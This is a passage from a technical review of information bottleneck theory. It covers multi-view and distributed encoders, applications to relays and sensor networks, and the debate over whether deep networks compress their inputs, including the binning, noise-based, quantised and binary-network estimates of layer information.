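Most multi-view data do not satisfy the independence assumption. Two photographs of one dog, for example, share its pose and the lighting as well as the label "dog". The estimates of complexity and relevance then lose their strict meaning. Relevance is less affected, because the joint decoder's loss on new data still gives a lower bound on it, however the views are related.

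The complexity formula adds up each description's irrelevant bits separately, so it counts shared irrelevant detail more than once. For two encoders, the total exceeds the complexity needed for quantising and binning by I(U₁;U₂|Y). In the auditor's example, this excess is the shared bit that the formula subtracts twice. The estimated point is still achievable, because binning does not require independence. But the point may be far from the true boundary, and the training objective penalises the encoders too heavily for detail they share.

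Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi (2025), in *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring*, reduce this penalty by replacing the separate priors with a joint one learned during training. For each class, the prior groups each encoder's descriptions into Gaussian clusters and learns how often each combination of clusters occurs. Suppose each of two encoders has two equally common clusters, and the clusters always match. With separate priors, the penalty for identifying the clusters is one bit per encoder, or two bits in total. The joint prior reduces this to one bit, because the first encoder's cluster determines the second's. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight encoders with four clusters each have 65,536 combinations for every class.

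The experiments used two to eight views of the same image, each distorted independently or showing only part of it. The comparison method penalised each view separately, without per-encoder decoders. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the joint prior raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.5% with two lightly distorted views, and from 44.7% to 52.9% with eight heavily distorted views. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy with two views was 42.6% without any penalty, 44.1% with separate penalties and 46.8% with the joint prior.

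These figures are better evidence than the single MNIST comparison because they are averages over five runs and the improvement appears in all ten settings in the main results table. But the table reports the best average test accuracy among the penalty weights tried and does not give the spread between runs. The experiments also do not show how the joint prior compares with the full objective that includes per-encoder decoders.

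Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that encoders may benefit from redundant representations. In the exact formula for independent views, if both encoders send the same fact about the target, the sum complexity and the relevance are the same as if only one had sent it, so any advantage from redundancy must come from learning with limited data. Redundancy is not enough when one view contains something useful that the others lack. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the information common to all views is sufficient for the task, and adds a module that looks for predictive information unique to each view.

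### Radio relays that do not know the code

One application that follows the theory almost exactly is in some mobile networks, where simple relays forward users' radio signals to a central processor over links of limited capacity. Zaidi and colleagues consider the case where information about which codes the users are using is available to the central processor but not to the relays. The relays therefore cannot decode the messages and can only compress the signals they receive.

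For a single user, the target Y is the transmitted signal, Xₖ is the signal at relay k, and Rₖ is the capacity of that relay's link. If the relays' signals are independent given the transmitted signal, the user's communication rate obeys the same inequalities as relevance in the region theorem. With several users, there is one inequality for each pairing of a group of users with a subset of relays. It is again optimal for the relays to compress and bin their signals, and the central processor can decode the compressed signals and the users' messages together.

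The two-sensor example can serve as a small network of this kind. If the user sends Gaussian signals, both relays have a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, and each link carries 1 bit per transmitted symbol, the user can communicate at up to 1 bit per symbol. A relay that knew the code could decode messages at almost that rate by itself and forward them over its 1-bit link. The second link would then be unnecessary, so not knowing the code doubles the link capacity needed here.

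### Sending only what a task needs

A second application is a network of devices with cameras, radar and other sensors that serve several tasks at once. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Information Bottleneck Theory for Multi-Modal Task-Aware Semantic Communication*, compute the loss with per-encoder terms for each task and add up the results. Their method also assigns sensors to tasks, within limits on how many connections each device can handle.

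Trying every combination of links between sensors and tasks is impractical because each would need its own trained networks. Two devices with three sensors each and two tasks already allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The method instead learns a probability for each link while it trains the encoders and decoders. On public data sets, it switched off up to 70.4% of the links and lowered the communication rate by up to 43.6%, with about the same quality as when every sensor took part.

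In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a system estimates a person's position from up to seven kinds of data, including colour images, depth maps, radar and Wi-Fi signals. Accuracy improved up to four kinds and then began to fall, while the computation grew more than 2.5-fold. In theory, an extra sensor can never reduce the achievable relevance, because its encoder can always send nothing. The decline is therefore another case in which training finds encoders that perform worse than the best possible ones. Zhou and colleagues allow any joint distribution of the sensor data, so the function they minimise is a training objective, not an exact formula for the necessary rate.

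### Finding which inputs matter

Murphy and Bassett use the distributed bottleneck to interpret data instead of transmitting it. They give every input feature its own bottleneck, so that the number of bits kept about each feature indicates how much it matters for predicting the target. Gradually lowering the penalty per bit should bring in the most useful features first. The two Gaussian sensors of unequal quality in the previous section behave this way.

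A feature that receives no bits may still be relevant. When two features carry much the same information and the objective penalizes each description separately, training may encode only one of them, as happened with the two equally good clinics. Which one is encoded can depend on the random start, so one should repeat the training several times before ruling a feature out.

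## The claim that deep networks compress their inputs, and the first tests of it

The neural encoders described so far compress because their training loss penalises complexity. Between 2015 and 2017, Naftali Tishby, first author on the 1999 paper, and two colleagues argued that ordinary deep networks also compress their inputs, although their training rewards only correct labels. They thought this was why such networks generalise, or predict well on data outside the training set. The idea attracted much attention, and within a year other researchers had tested most of it.

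### Four claims in one theory

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, which Tishby wrote with Noga Zaslavsky in 2015, treats every layer of a network as a representation of the input. A layer computes its activations, the output values of its units, from the previous layer alone. The target, the input and the layers therefore form a Markov chain,

Y – X – U₁ – U₂ – … – U_m,

where U₁, U₂ and so on are now successive layers of one network rather than separate encoders. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the input or the label than the layer before it.

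Each layer then has a complexity and a relevance, so one can plot it as a point and see how far it lies from the bottleneck curve. The 2015 paper sketches the path that the layers might follow but contains no measurements. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach the best point on the curve, but they expected training to move layers towards it. They also concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", because the finite-sample bounds described earlier get worse as complexity grows. The bounds do not establish this, since a weak guarantee for complex representations does not show that those representations generalise badly.

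*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) added experiments and bolder conclusions. Between them, the two papers make four claims:

- The layers form a Markov chain, and training brings them close to the bottleneck curve.
- Training has two phases. In the fitting phase, the layers gain information about both the input and the label. In the compression phase, which is much longer, they lose information about the input.
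- The noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.
- The compression causes good generalisation.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a network might compress for some reason other than noise, or compress without generalising better.

Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each small random batch of training examples, so every update is partly random. Early in training, the average gradient is large compared with its variation between batches, and the weights drift steadily towards lower error. Later the variation dominates and the weights diffuse, or wander at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this diffusion makes the weights as random as a low training error allows, and that such weights maximise H(X|U), the uncertainty about the input that remains once a layer's activations are known. Since H(X) is fixed, maximising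 H(X|U) would minimise I(X;U).

### The 2017 experiment

The main experiment is small enough to run on a laptop. It goes as follows:

1. List all 4,096 strings of 12 bits and treat them as equally likely. The bits stand for 12 points on a sphere, and the label is a yes-or-no rule that does not change when the sphere rotates.
2. Build a fully connected network with 12 inputs, five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, and 2 output units. The hidden units use the tanh function, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
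3. Choose random starting weights and a random training set, and train with stochastic gradient descent on the usual classification loss, without regularisation.
4. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), feed in all 4,096 strings and record the activations. Replace each activation by the number of the bin it falls into, with 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.
5. Treat each layer's combination of bin numbers as a single symbol U, and compute I(X;U) and I(U;Y) by counting.
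6. Repeat with 50 different random starts and training sets, and average the results.

Published descriptions of the experiment give different layer widths. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran it with the original code and batches of 256 examples. They describe seven hidden layers of widths 12-10-7-5-4-3-2, but this count includes the input and output layers. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, gives 12-10-8-6-4-2-1 for the networks in the comparison of training-set sizes.

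The information plane has I(X;U) on the horizontal axis and I(U;Y) on the vertical axis, and each layer traces a path across it during training. In the 2017 plots, the layers first moved up and to the right as they gained both kinds of information. They then moved slowly to the left for most of training, as they lost information about the input. When 85% of the strings were used for training, the layers kept their information about the label during this second phase. When only 5% were used, they lost some of it, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted as overfitting. Among networks with one to six hidden layers, the deeper ones finished fitting in fewer epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby placed the start of the compression at the point where the gradients changed from drift to diffusion.

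They also reported that the trained layers lay on or very near the bottleneck curve. This shows little more than that the layers kept the information about the label. Because the input almost completely determines the label here, the curve is very nearly the pair of straight lines described earlier for deterministic targets, with its corner at about one bit. A layer that keeps everything about the label is therefore on the flat part whether it keeps two bits about the input or eight.

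The Markov chain holds for any plain feed-forward network. Alomrani points out that it fails for networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, although the outputs of successive residual blocks still form a chain. The review prints the resulting inequalities the wrong way round. Even in a plain network, the measured mutual information need not obey the data-processing inequality, because it is calculated from binned activations, while each layer passes on its exact activations.

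### Why tanh units seem to compress

Saxe and colleagues first presented their tests at a conference in 2018. They reproduced the two phases, then changed one thing, replacing tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU was already the more common choice in practice. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the researchers divided the range between the smallest and largest values seen during training into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

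They explained the difference with a network that has a single hidden unit. The input X is a standard Gaussian, the unit computes h = f(wX) with weight w, and U is the bin that h falls into. Since X determines U, I(X;U) equals the entropy H(U), which depends only on how the activations spread over the bins. The table gives H(U) for the 30 tanh bins and for a ReLU unit with bins of the same width.

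| Weight w | tanh unit, bits | ReLU unit, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.11 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

With a small weight, the tanh unit's activations fall in only a few bins around zero. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30. With a large weight the unit saturates, so nearly every activation falls in the first or the last bin, and the entropy falls towards one bit. Half of the ReLU unit's activations are always zero, but the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

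Weights normally start small and grow during training. A tanh network has to increase them, because with small weights it can compute only an approximately linear function. The estimate therefore rises and then falls, even if the network doesn't learn which features are irrelevant. Saturation also limits the estimate for each layer. If every unit in the 2017 network were fully saturated, the estimates for its hidden layers could be at most 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 bits.

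The result also depends on where the bin edges are. In another run, Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly in the unit's input, wX, instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near output values of −1 and 1. Most layers of the same tanh network then showed no compression. The network does not use bins, so its computation is no basis for preferring either spacing. Without bins or added noise, the true value of I(X;U) is generally infinite for continuous inputs, as the next section explains.

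Other activation functions and estimators gave similar results. The softsign function, which also levels off on both sides but more slowly than tanh, showed modest compression. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, showed none. An estimator that adds Gaussian noise to the activations and one based on distances between neighbouring points both showed compression in tanh layers and none in ReLU layers. The same was true of a larger network trained on the MNIST digits, except in its last layer, which has saturating units in both versions. Each MNIST plot comes from a single training run, while the results from these two estimators on the original task are averages over 50 runs.

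These tests show that the second of the two claimed phases of training is not a general property of deep networks, at least as measured here. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, rightly add that this does not rule out compression altogether. A ReLU layer whose information about the input rises throughout training may still end with much less than the input contains, because its random starting weights had already discarded a lot.

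### Networks where nobody needs bins

To find out whether something other than saturation could cause compression, Saxe and colleagues turned to deep linear networks, whose units simply pass on a weighted sum. A "teacher" network with random weights generated noisy targets from Gaussian inputs, and a linear "student" learned to reproduce them. All the activations are then Gaussian. If one adds noise of variance 1 to each unit for the purpose of the analysis, the information has an exact formula,

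I(X;U) = ½ log|I + WΣWᵀ|,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and W is the combined weight matrix up to that layer. (The main text of the paper leaves out the ½, which does not affect whether the value rises or falls.) The test error also has an exact formula, so one can follow both quantities through training without estimating either.

Two student networks, each with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, never compressed, although one learned the task well and the other overfitted badly. They were supposed to differ in the number of training examples, since overfitting in linear networks is worst when that number equals the number of inputs. But the paper gives 100 examples for both, so the figure for the student that did well is probably a misprint.

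Conversely, a tanh network trained on 30% of the 12-bit strings overfitted modestly while its layers kept compressing. The ReLU networks had generalised well on the original task without a compression phase, so the experiments include all four combinations of good or poor generalisation with and without compression. They show that compression, as measured in these plots, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, though it might still help in some networks.

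Saxe and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their linear experiments. Every direction in the input had the same variance and was equally likely to matter to the teacher. In real data, the directions that vary most may also be the most useful, and Saxe and colleagues did not investigate that case.

### Training without noise

Saxe and colleagues tested the claim about noise by training tanh and ReLU networks with both stochastic and full-batch gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent computes each update from the entire training set, so the updates contain no randomness. The plots were largely the same for both methods, and only the tanh networks compressed. Compression in tanh networks therefore does not need noisy gradients.

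The change from drift to diffusion also occurs in ReLU and linear networks that never compress. In the 2017 plots of tanh networks, this change and the start of compression occurred at about the same time, but that does not show that one causes the other.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. Diffusion makes the weights vary between training runs, but H(X|U) measures uncertainty about the input of a single trained network, whose weights are fixed. Separate runs could end with very different weights, and each resulting network could still give every one of the 4,096 strings its own pattern of activations, which would make H(X|U) zero in all of them. Alomrani likewise notes that the 2017 paper does not derive the step from diffusion to a higher H(X|U).

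Noise may still have some influence. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews an experiment in which training with stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than training with Adam, another common method.

### Inputs that the task does not need

A good network has to ignore inputs that are pure noise, so it may seem odd that a network could do well without discarding irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues built a task with such inputs for a linear network. The teacher used 30 inputs and ignored the other 70, and they measured the information about each group separately.

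Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Information about the 30 relevant ones increased strongly, and the total showed no compression phase. The network was discarding information about the irrelevant inputs, but it did so while fitting the task, not in a later phase. The information plane did not show this loss because I(X;U) combines the information about both groups.

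This result is the most favourable to the original theory because it supports the theory's basic intuition. But it contradicts the proposed timing and suggests that I(X;U) is a poor way to detect the effect. The measurement is also hard to repeat outside a constructed example, because in most real tasks nobody knows beforehand which parts of the input are irrelevant.

### The original authors' reply

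Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to the paper by Saxe and colleagues on the public forum OpenReview in 2017, while the conference was still reviewing it. *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (2021) gives the title of their response as "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), they objected to the binning of ReLU activations.

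The objection has some merit. ReLU activations have no natural range, so with bins of a fixed width the estimate rises simply because the weights grow, as the table for the single unit shows. A rise in the estimate therefore doesn't prove that the layer carries more information about the input. But the same reasoning undermines the original result, because the fall in the estimate for tanh units is equally mechanical.

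Saxe and colleagues responded by trying other estimators and still did not find the two phases in ReLU networks. They also argued that better estimation cannot settle the matter, because the quantity has no finite value to estimate until one chooses which bins or how much noise to assume.

The reply does not affect most of the other tests. The full-batch experiment found compression in tanh networks without any gradient noise, so it counts against the claim that noise causes compression even if the treatment of ReLU was faulty. The overfitted network also used tanh, so it remains a problem for the link between compression and generalisation. The tests on linear networks involved no binning.

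### Later searches for compression

Several groups then looked for compression in ReLU networks with different estimators, and some found it. Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, used a hashing method that tends to put nearby activations into the same bucket. Geiger reports that they saw compression on MNIST with both tanh and ReLU units, in a network much like the one where Saxe and colleagues had seen it only with tanh.

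*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) addresses the problem of scale more directly. The edges of its bins follow the percentiles of the activations in each layer at each epoch, so multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the estimate unchanged. With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed, but there was no compression on average over random starting weights. Depending on those weights, the information could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or hardly change. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced compression, possibly because it left many units inactive.

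The title therefore overstates the results. The networks followed different paths depending on their random initialization, which is hard to reconcile with a universal second phase. But the results do show that compression can occur in units that do not saturate on both sides, so saturation is not the only cause.

*What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) avoids bins. It studies a large residual network with ReLU-type units, and measures a layer's information by training other networks to reconstruct the image and predict the label from its activations. The estimate of information about the input fell late in training, and images reconstructed from the layers lost details unrelated to their class. This is closer to what most people would mean by forgetting irrelevant information. However, the method measures only what the reconstruction network can extract, so a fall could mean that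 the information has gone or that it has become harder to decode.

By 2020 Geiger could compare 20 lines of work, including the original paper:

| Did the layers compress? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes | 6 |
| No | 5 |
| In some settings only | 9 |

Shwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the five studies that found no compression, a study of ensembles of infinitely wide networks. But counting the studies can't settle the question, because they did not all measure the same thing. Geiger argues that results from two information planes can contradict each other only if both come from the same estimator. Otherwise the planes show different quantities on axes with the same labels.

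In his view, most of the estimators respond to the geometry of the activations. Suppose 512 data points belong to four equally common classes. If every point falls into its own bin, the estimate of I(X;U) is 9 bits. If training pulls each class into a tight cluster inside its own bin, the estimate drops to 2 bits, even though any two points still have slightly different activations and a precise enough measurement could tell them apart. Shrinking all the activations towards zero also lowers the estimate if the bins stay the same. On this reading, the plots for ordinary networks show how the activations cluster or shrink, which may be worth knowing, but they do not show that the network has lost information about its input.

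Geiger also found the published evidence against a causal link between this kind of compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) has since repeated the comparison with more activation functions, including swish and leaky ReLU.

### Reading an information-plane plot

Five details determine what such a plot can establish:

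- Activation function: a fall in tanh or sigmoid layers may only reflect saturation. Many ReLU networks end in a softmax or sigmoid layer, so compression in that layer alone is not evidence about the hidden ones.
- Estimator: look for the noise level or the rule for choosing bins, and whether it stays fixed or adapts as the activations grow. A fixed scale confuses a change in size with a change in information.
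- Bin width: repeat the plot with bins half and twice as wide. If the estimate sits at the logarithm of the number of samples, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 strings and 13.3 bits for 10,000 test images, every sample has its own bin and the plot cannot show any change.
- Number of runs: an average can hide paths that go in opposite directions, and a single run may show any one of them. The individual runs should be visible.
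- Part of the claim: a path that turns left bears only on the two phases. Testing whether noise is the cause also requires full-batch training, and testing the link with generalisation requires networks that differ in compression, along with their errors on new data.

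## Measuring information inside a trained network

Saxe and colleagues argued that a layer's information about the input is not finite until someone chooses bins or a noise level. An ordinary layer is a deterministic function of its input, so its complexity I(X;U) equals its entropy H(U). If the input is continuous, U usually takes a continuum of values, and its entropy is infinite because writing down a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. Scaling the values down does not change this, since a unit that divides its input by a million loses no information.

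*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves this for almost every choice of weights in networks with tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU units (leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero). The result doesn't always hold for plain ReLU layers, because they can turn a whole range of inputs into the same output.

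Experiments use a finite data set, so I(X;U) is constant instead of infinite. With tanh units, almost every choice of weights maps N different inputs to N different activations. If the inputs are equally likely, I(X;U) equals log N and I(U;Y) equals I(X;Y) in every layer and at every epoch. For the 4,096 strings of the 2017 experiment, the complexity is 12 bits even in the layer with three units, where the activations are 4,096 distinct points inside a cube. A correct information plane for that network would show every layer at the same point throughout training.

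### How bins turn clustering into compression

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, use a network with one tanh unit to show why the curves move. The input x can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the first three values belong to one class and the last to the other. During training the weight w grows and the bias stays near −2.3w, so the unit computes tanh[w(x − 2.3)]. The table gives the unit's information about the input, in bits, when its output range from −1 to 1 is divided into equal bins.

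| Weight w | 2 bins | 30 bins | 20,000 bins | No bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 |

As w grows, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 crowd together near −1. With 30 bins, two of these outputs share a bin by w = 1 and all three do by w = 2, so the estimate falls after rising to 2 bits. With 20,000 bins the estimate falls later, and with two bins it never falls, because the three outputs share a bin from the start. The unit is the same in every column, and its four outputs stay distinct whenever w is above zero.

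The network from 2017 behaves the same way. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed its curves with ever finer bins, the curves converged to the constant 12 bits. Coarse bins cause a different problem in ReLU networks. In *Information Bottleneck*, the exact analysis of quantised networks from the previous section, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen found that estimates for a ReLU network violated the data-processing inequality when they used 30 bins. Geiger describes another violation, in a network whose third hidden layer has two units and whose fourth has twelve. Although the fourth layer receives the input only through the third, its estimate was higher throughout training because twelve units have more combinations of bins than two.

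Coarse bins do not help in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins for each unit of a convolutional MNIST network, and the estimate for 10,000 images stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in all layers and at all epochs. Saxe and colleagues added noise to the activations for the analysis alone, but this still requires choosing the width of the noise, which has the same role as the bin width.

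### Different representations with the same score

Kolchinsky and colleagues point out a separate problem with the vertical axis. When the input determines the label, every layer of an accurate classifier has a relevance close to H(Y). The layers can differ in complexity but cannot trade relevance for it, contrary to what the 2017 paper suggested. The same holds approximately if the label is almost a function of the input.

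Even if complexity were finite, complexity and relevance would leave out much of what makes a representation useful. Mutual information does not change when the values of U are relabeled one-to-one, so Amjad and Geiger show that two representations can have the same complexity and relevance even though one is easier to classify from. In a small version of their example, there are four equally likely inputs, with the first and third in class 0 and the second and fourth in class 1. One network outputs 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and another outputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Both have a complexity of 2 bits and a relevance of 1 bit, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly from the first network's output and only half of them from the second's.

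Robustness can differ too. In another of their examples, class 0 inputs have a first coordinate between 0 and 0.5 and a second close to 0, while class 1 inputs have a first coordinate close to 0 and a second between 0.5 and 1. A network can separate the classes by checking whether the sum of the coordinates exceeds 0.5, or whether the second coordinate exceeds 0.25. Both rules give the same value of the bottleneck objective, but if a little noise moves a class 1 input from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.45), only the second rule still classifies it correctly.

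Amjad and Geiger suggest adding noise to the representation, quantising it, or including the final decision rule in the measurement. The first two make the complexity finite, and all three can break some of these ties because they depend on how far apart the activations are. For instance, thresholding the outputs at 0.5 leaves the first of the two networks with 1 bit of relevance and the second with none. But the two rules in the robustness example still tie after thresholding.

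### Networks with noise built in

Goldfeld and colleagues make the noise part of the network. Every hidden unit adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its output, during and after training, and the next layer receives only the noisy value. (The paper writes β for σ, which is unrelated to the multiplier.) I(X;U) is then finite, depends on the weights, and measures how much information about the input is available to the later layers of this noisy network.

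The noise must be small enough to leave the network largely unchanged. Goldfeld and colleagues checked this with convolutional networks on MNIST, each trained from eight random starts.

| Network | Validation errors, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

For small σ, the internal representations also resembled those of the network without noise. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy take this as support for using noisy networks as a proxy for deterministic ones, at a noise level of about 0.01 for tanh units. The proxy seems reasonable for accuracy and the layout of the activations, but it can't be for the information, which changes during training in noisy networks and stays constant in deterministic ones.

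Running the network gives a layer's activation before the layer's own Gaussian noise is added, so the layer's distribution is a mixture of Gaussians centred on such points. To estimate the information, the method samples the points, evaluates the entropy of the mixture by simulation, and subtracts the average entropy for a fixed input. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks as 1/√n for n samples but grows exponentially with the number of units. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% in one of the plots would have required 4 billion samples, but Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. They also sometimes chose a larger noise level σ than was best for the network, because a small σ needs more samples.

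In the one-unit network with σ = 0.01, the information rises and then dips twice, near epochs 1,000 and 10,000, as the outputs for the three inputs of the same class merge. With much larger noise, these outputs are never distinguishable, and the information rises throughout as the two classes move apart. Although the information is well defined in both cases, whether it falls depends on σ.

The 12-bit task showed the same pattern on a larger scale. With tanh units and σ = 0.005, the information in the three-unit layer rose until epoch 28, while the activations spread out along a curve. From about epoch 80 the activations began to cluster, mostly with others of the same class, and the information fell. It fell further when the saturating units later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that keeps its weight matrices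 close to orthonormal, which limits how far units can saturate. This almost eliminated the compression, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

Activations can also cluster without saturation. A purely linear version of the network compressed because it projected the inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. A small network of leaky ReLU units, whose starting weights the researchers had chosen to demonstrate this effect, also compressed. The ordinary ReLU version showed almost no compression, because its positive activations can keep spreading out.

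In the noisy networks, the entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the true information, although the values differed. In a deterministic network, the older binned curves therefore remain a usable measure of clustering, even though they do not estimate I(X;U). In the wide MNIST network the binned entropy stayed at its maximum, so Goldfeld and colleagues looked at single units and at distances between images instead. The binned entropy of most units in the third layer fell slowly over 128 epochs. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers already separated the distances between images of the same digit from the distances between images of different digits, while the two convolutional layers did little to separate them.

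### Networks with limited precision

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so in principle one could compute a layer's information exactly by counting. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the result is close to log N and not very informative. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore trained networks with 8-bit activations. After each layer, the program rounds every activation to one of 256 equally spaced values between the smallest and largest in that layer, and passes on only the rounded values. The next layer therefore cannot use the distinctions lost in rounding, as it still can when activations are binned post hoc.

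The calculation is short. If n_g of the N equally likely inputs produce the same pattern g of activations, then

I(X;U) = log N − (1/N) Σ n_g log n_g,

where the sum runs over the patterns. If 10,000 images fall into ten equal groups, for example, this gives 13.29 − 9.97 = 3.32 bits.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the 12-bit task for 8,000 epochs, and measured the information over all 4,096 strings. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer gained information, with a brief dip along the way, and then lost some. Information in the earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant. In the ReLU networks, no hidden layer compressed, and the last one gained a little information after about 1,800 epochs. The softmax output layer compressed in both kinds of network.

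These results therefore partly support both sides of the dispute. The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw in tanh layers was not purely a product of their binning, though here it appears in only one hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues were right that compression depends on the activation function.

Precision affects the results as much as bin width did. With 4 bits, more layers lost visible amounts of information and the plots resembled the old binned ones, but the networks also fitted the task less well. With 32 bits, almost nothing was lost between layers. However, the three precisions give three different networks, whereas changing the bin width only changes how one network is measured. The method measures how many inputs remain distinguishable at each layer of a network with a given precision, which is useful to know if the network will run on hardware with that precision.

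Lorenzen and colleagues also trained 20 networks on MNIST, with ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. These networks had small compression phases at around 1,500 epochs, but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and nearly all their layers kept the maximum information throughout training, even at 8-bit precision.

### Binary networks

Restricting each activation to 0 or 1 reduces the number of patterns much further. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, first asked how many samples such an analysis needs. A layer of d binary units has 2^d possible patterns. When there are far more patterns than samples, nearly every sample shows a new pattern, and the estimated entropy stays near log N, where N is the number of samples. In a simulation with 1,000 samples of independent bits, the estimates began to fall below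 the true entropy at seven or eight units.

Their rule allows about seven units for the 800 or so validation strings of the 12-bit task and ten for 10,000 test images. At that limit the error is small. If all 1,024 patterns of ten units are equally common, an entropy estimate from 10,000 samples is about 0.07 bits too low on average. An earlier study analysed layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million possible patterns, using at most 60,000 images.

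Nothnagel and Geiger also call the 8-bit results unreliable, since eight units of 8 bits have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns and would need some 10³⁵ samples. This objection seems too strong for the 12-bit task, where the 4,096 strings are the entire population. Lorenzen and colleagues had nothing to estimate there, and a value of log N is correct. The objection does apply to their MNIST results if the aim is to learn about new digits, because even the two-unit layer has 65,536 possible patterns, nearly as many as MNIST has images.

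The main experiment covered 125 combinations of data set, architecture and weight decay, with three runs of each, for a total of 375 networks. The data sets were the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Nothnagel and Geiger measured compression as the fraction of a layer's peak information that was missing, on average, over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. This fraction was at least 25% in a large majority of experiments.

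This shows that binary layers usually end with less information than they had earlier in training, but it does not confirm the two phases reported in 2017. The measure is positive whenever the peak comes before the end of training, even if the information is rising again in the last epochs. In the networks the paper plots, the peak came at the first epoch. Random starting weights give binary units a wide variety of patterns, while the small starting weights of a tanh network put all its activations into a few central bins. Whether a plot begins with a rise may therefore depend on the type of unit.

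Exact values can be informative when the layer is small enough. One network trained on MNIST reached 96.8% accuracy and ended with slightly more than log 10 = 3.32 bits in its last hidden layer, which suggests that the layer's patterns had mostly collapsed to ten, one for each digit. In a FashionMNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with almost as much information as the layer before it, so it did little more than relabel that layer's patterns and could probably be removed.

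Nothnagel and Geiger also compared each layer's final information with the network's validation accuracy, across weight decays and random starts. A negative rank correlation means that networks with more compressed layers tended to be more accurate. The 19 correlations ranged from −0.761, for one architecture on MNIST, to +0.857, for another on FashionMNIST. Of the 16 statistically significant correlations, 12 were positive and four were negative. The sign could change with layer width even on the same data. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.642 for the standard LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and +0.490 for a group of variants with narrower layers.

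The range of weight decays probably explains part of this. In some architectures, accuracy first rose and then fell as the weight decay increased, so the correlation's sign can depend on which weight decays the experiment included. Also, I(X;U) falls whether a layer loses irrelevant detail or information about the label. Two of the 12 positive correlations come from layers of eight and ten units on the 12-bit task, which are too wide for the number of samples.

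The method answers its question exactly only for small binary layers, and the results need not carry over to networks with real-valued activations.

### Reconstructing what a layer receives

A fourth approach replaces mutual information with a measure of how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, all far larger than any network in the exact analyses. Because a convolutional layer processes its input in small patches, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images for each layer, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear decoder to predict the patch from that output. Recoverability is the share of variance that the decoder explains on patches from 8,000 other images.

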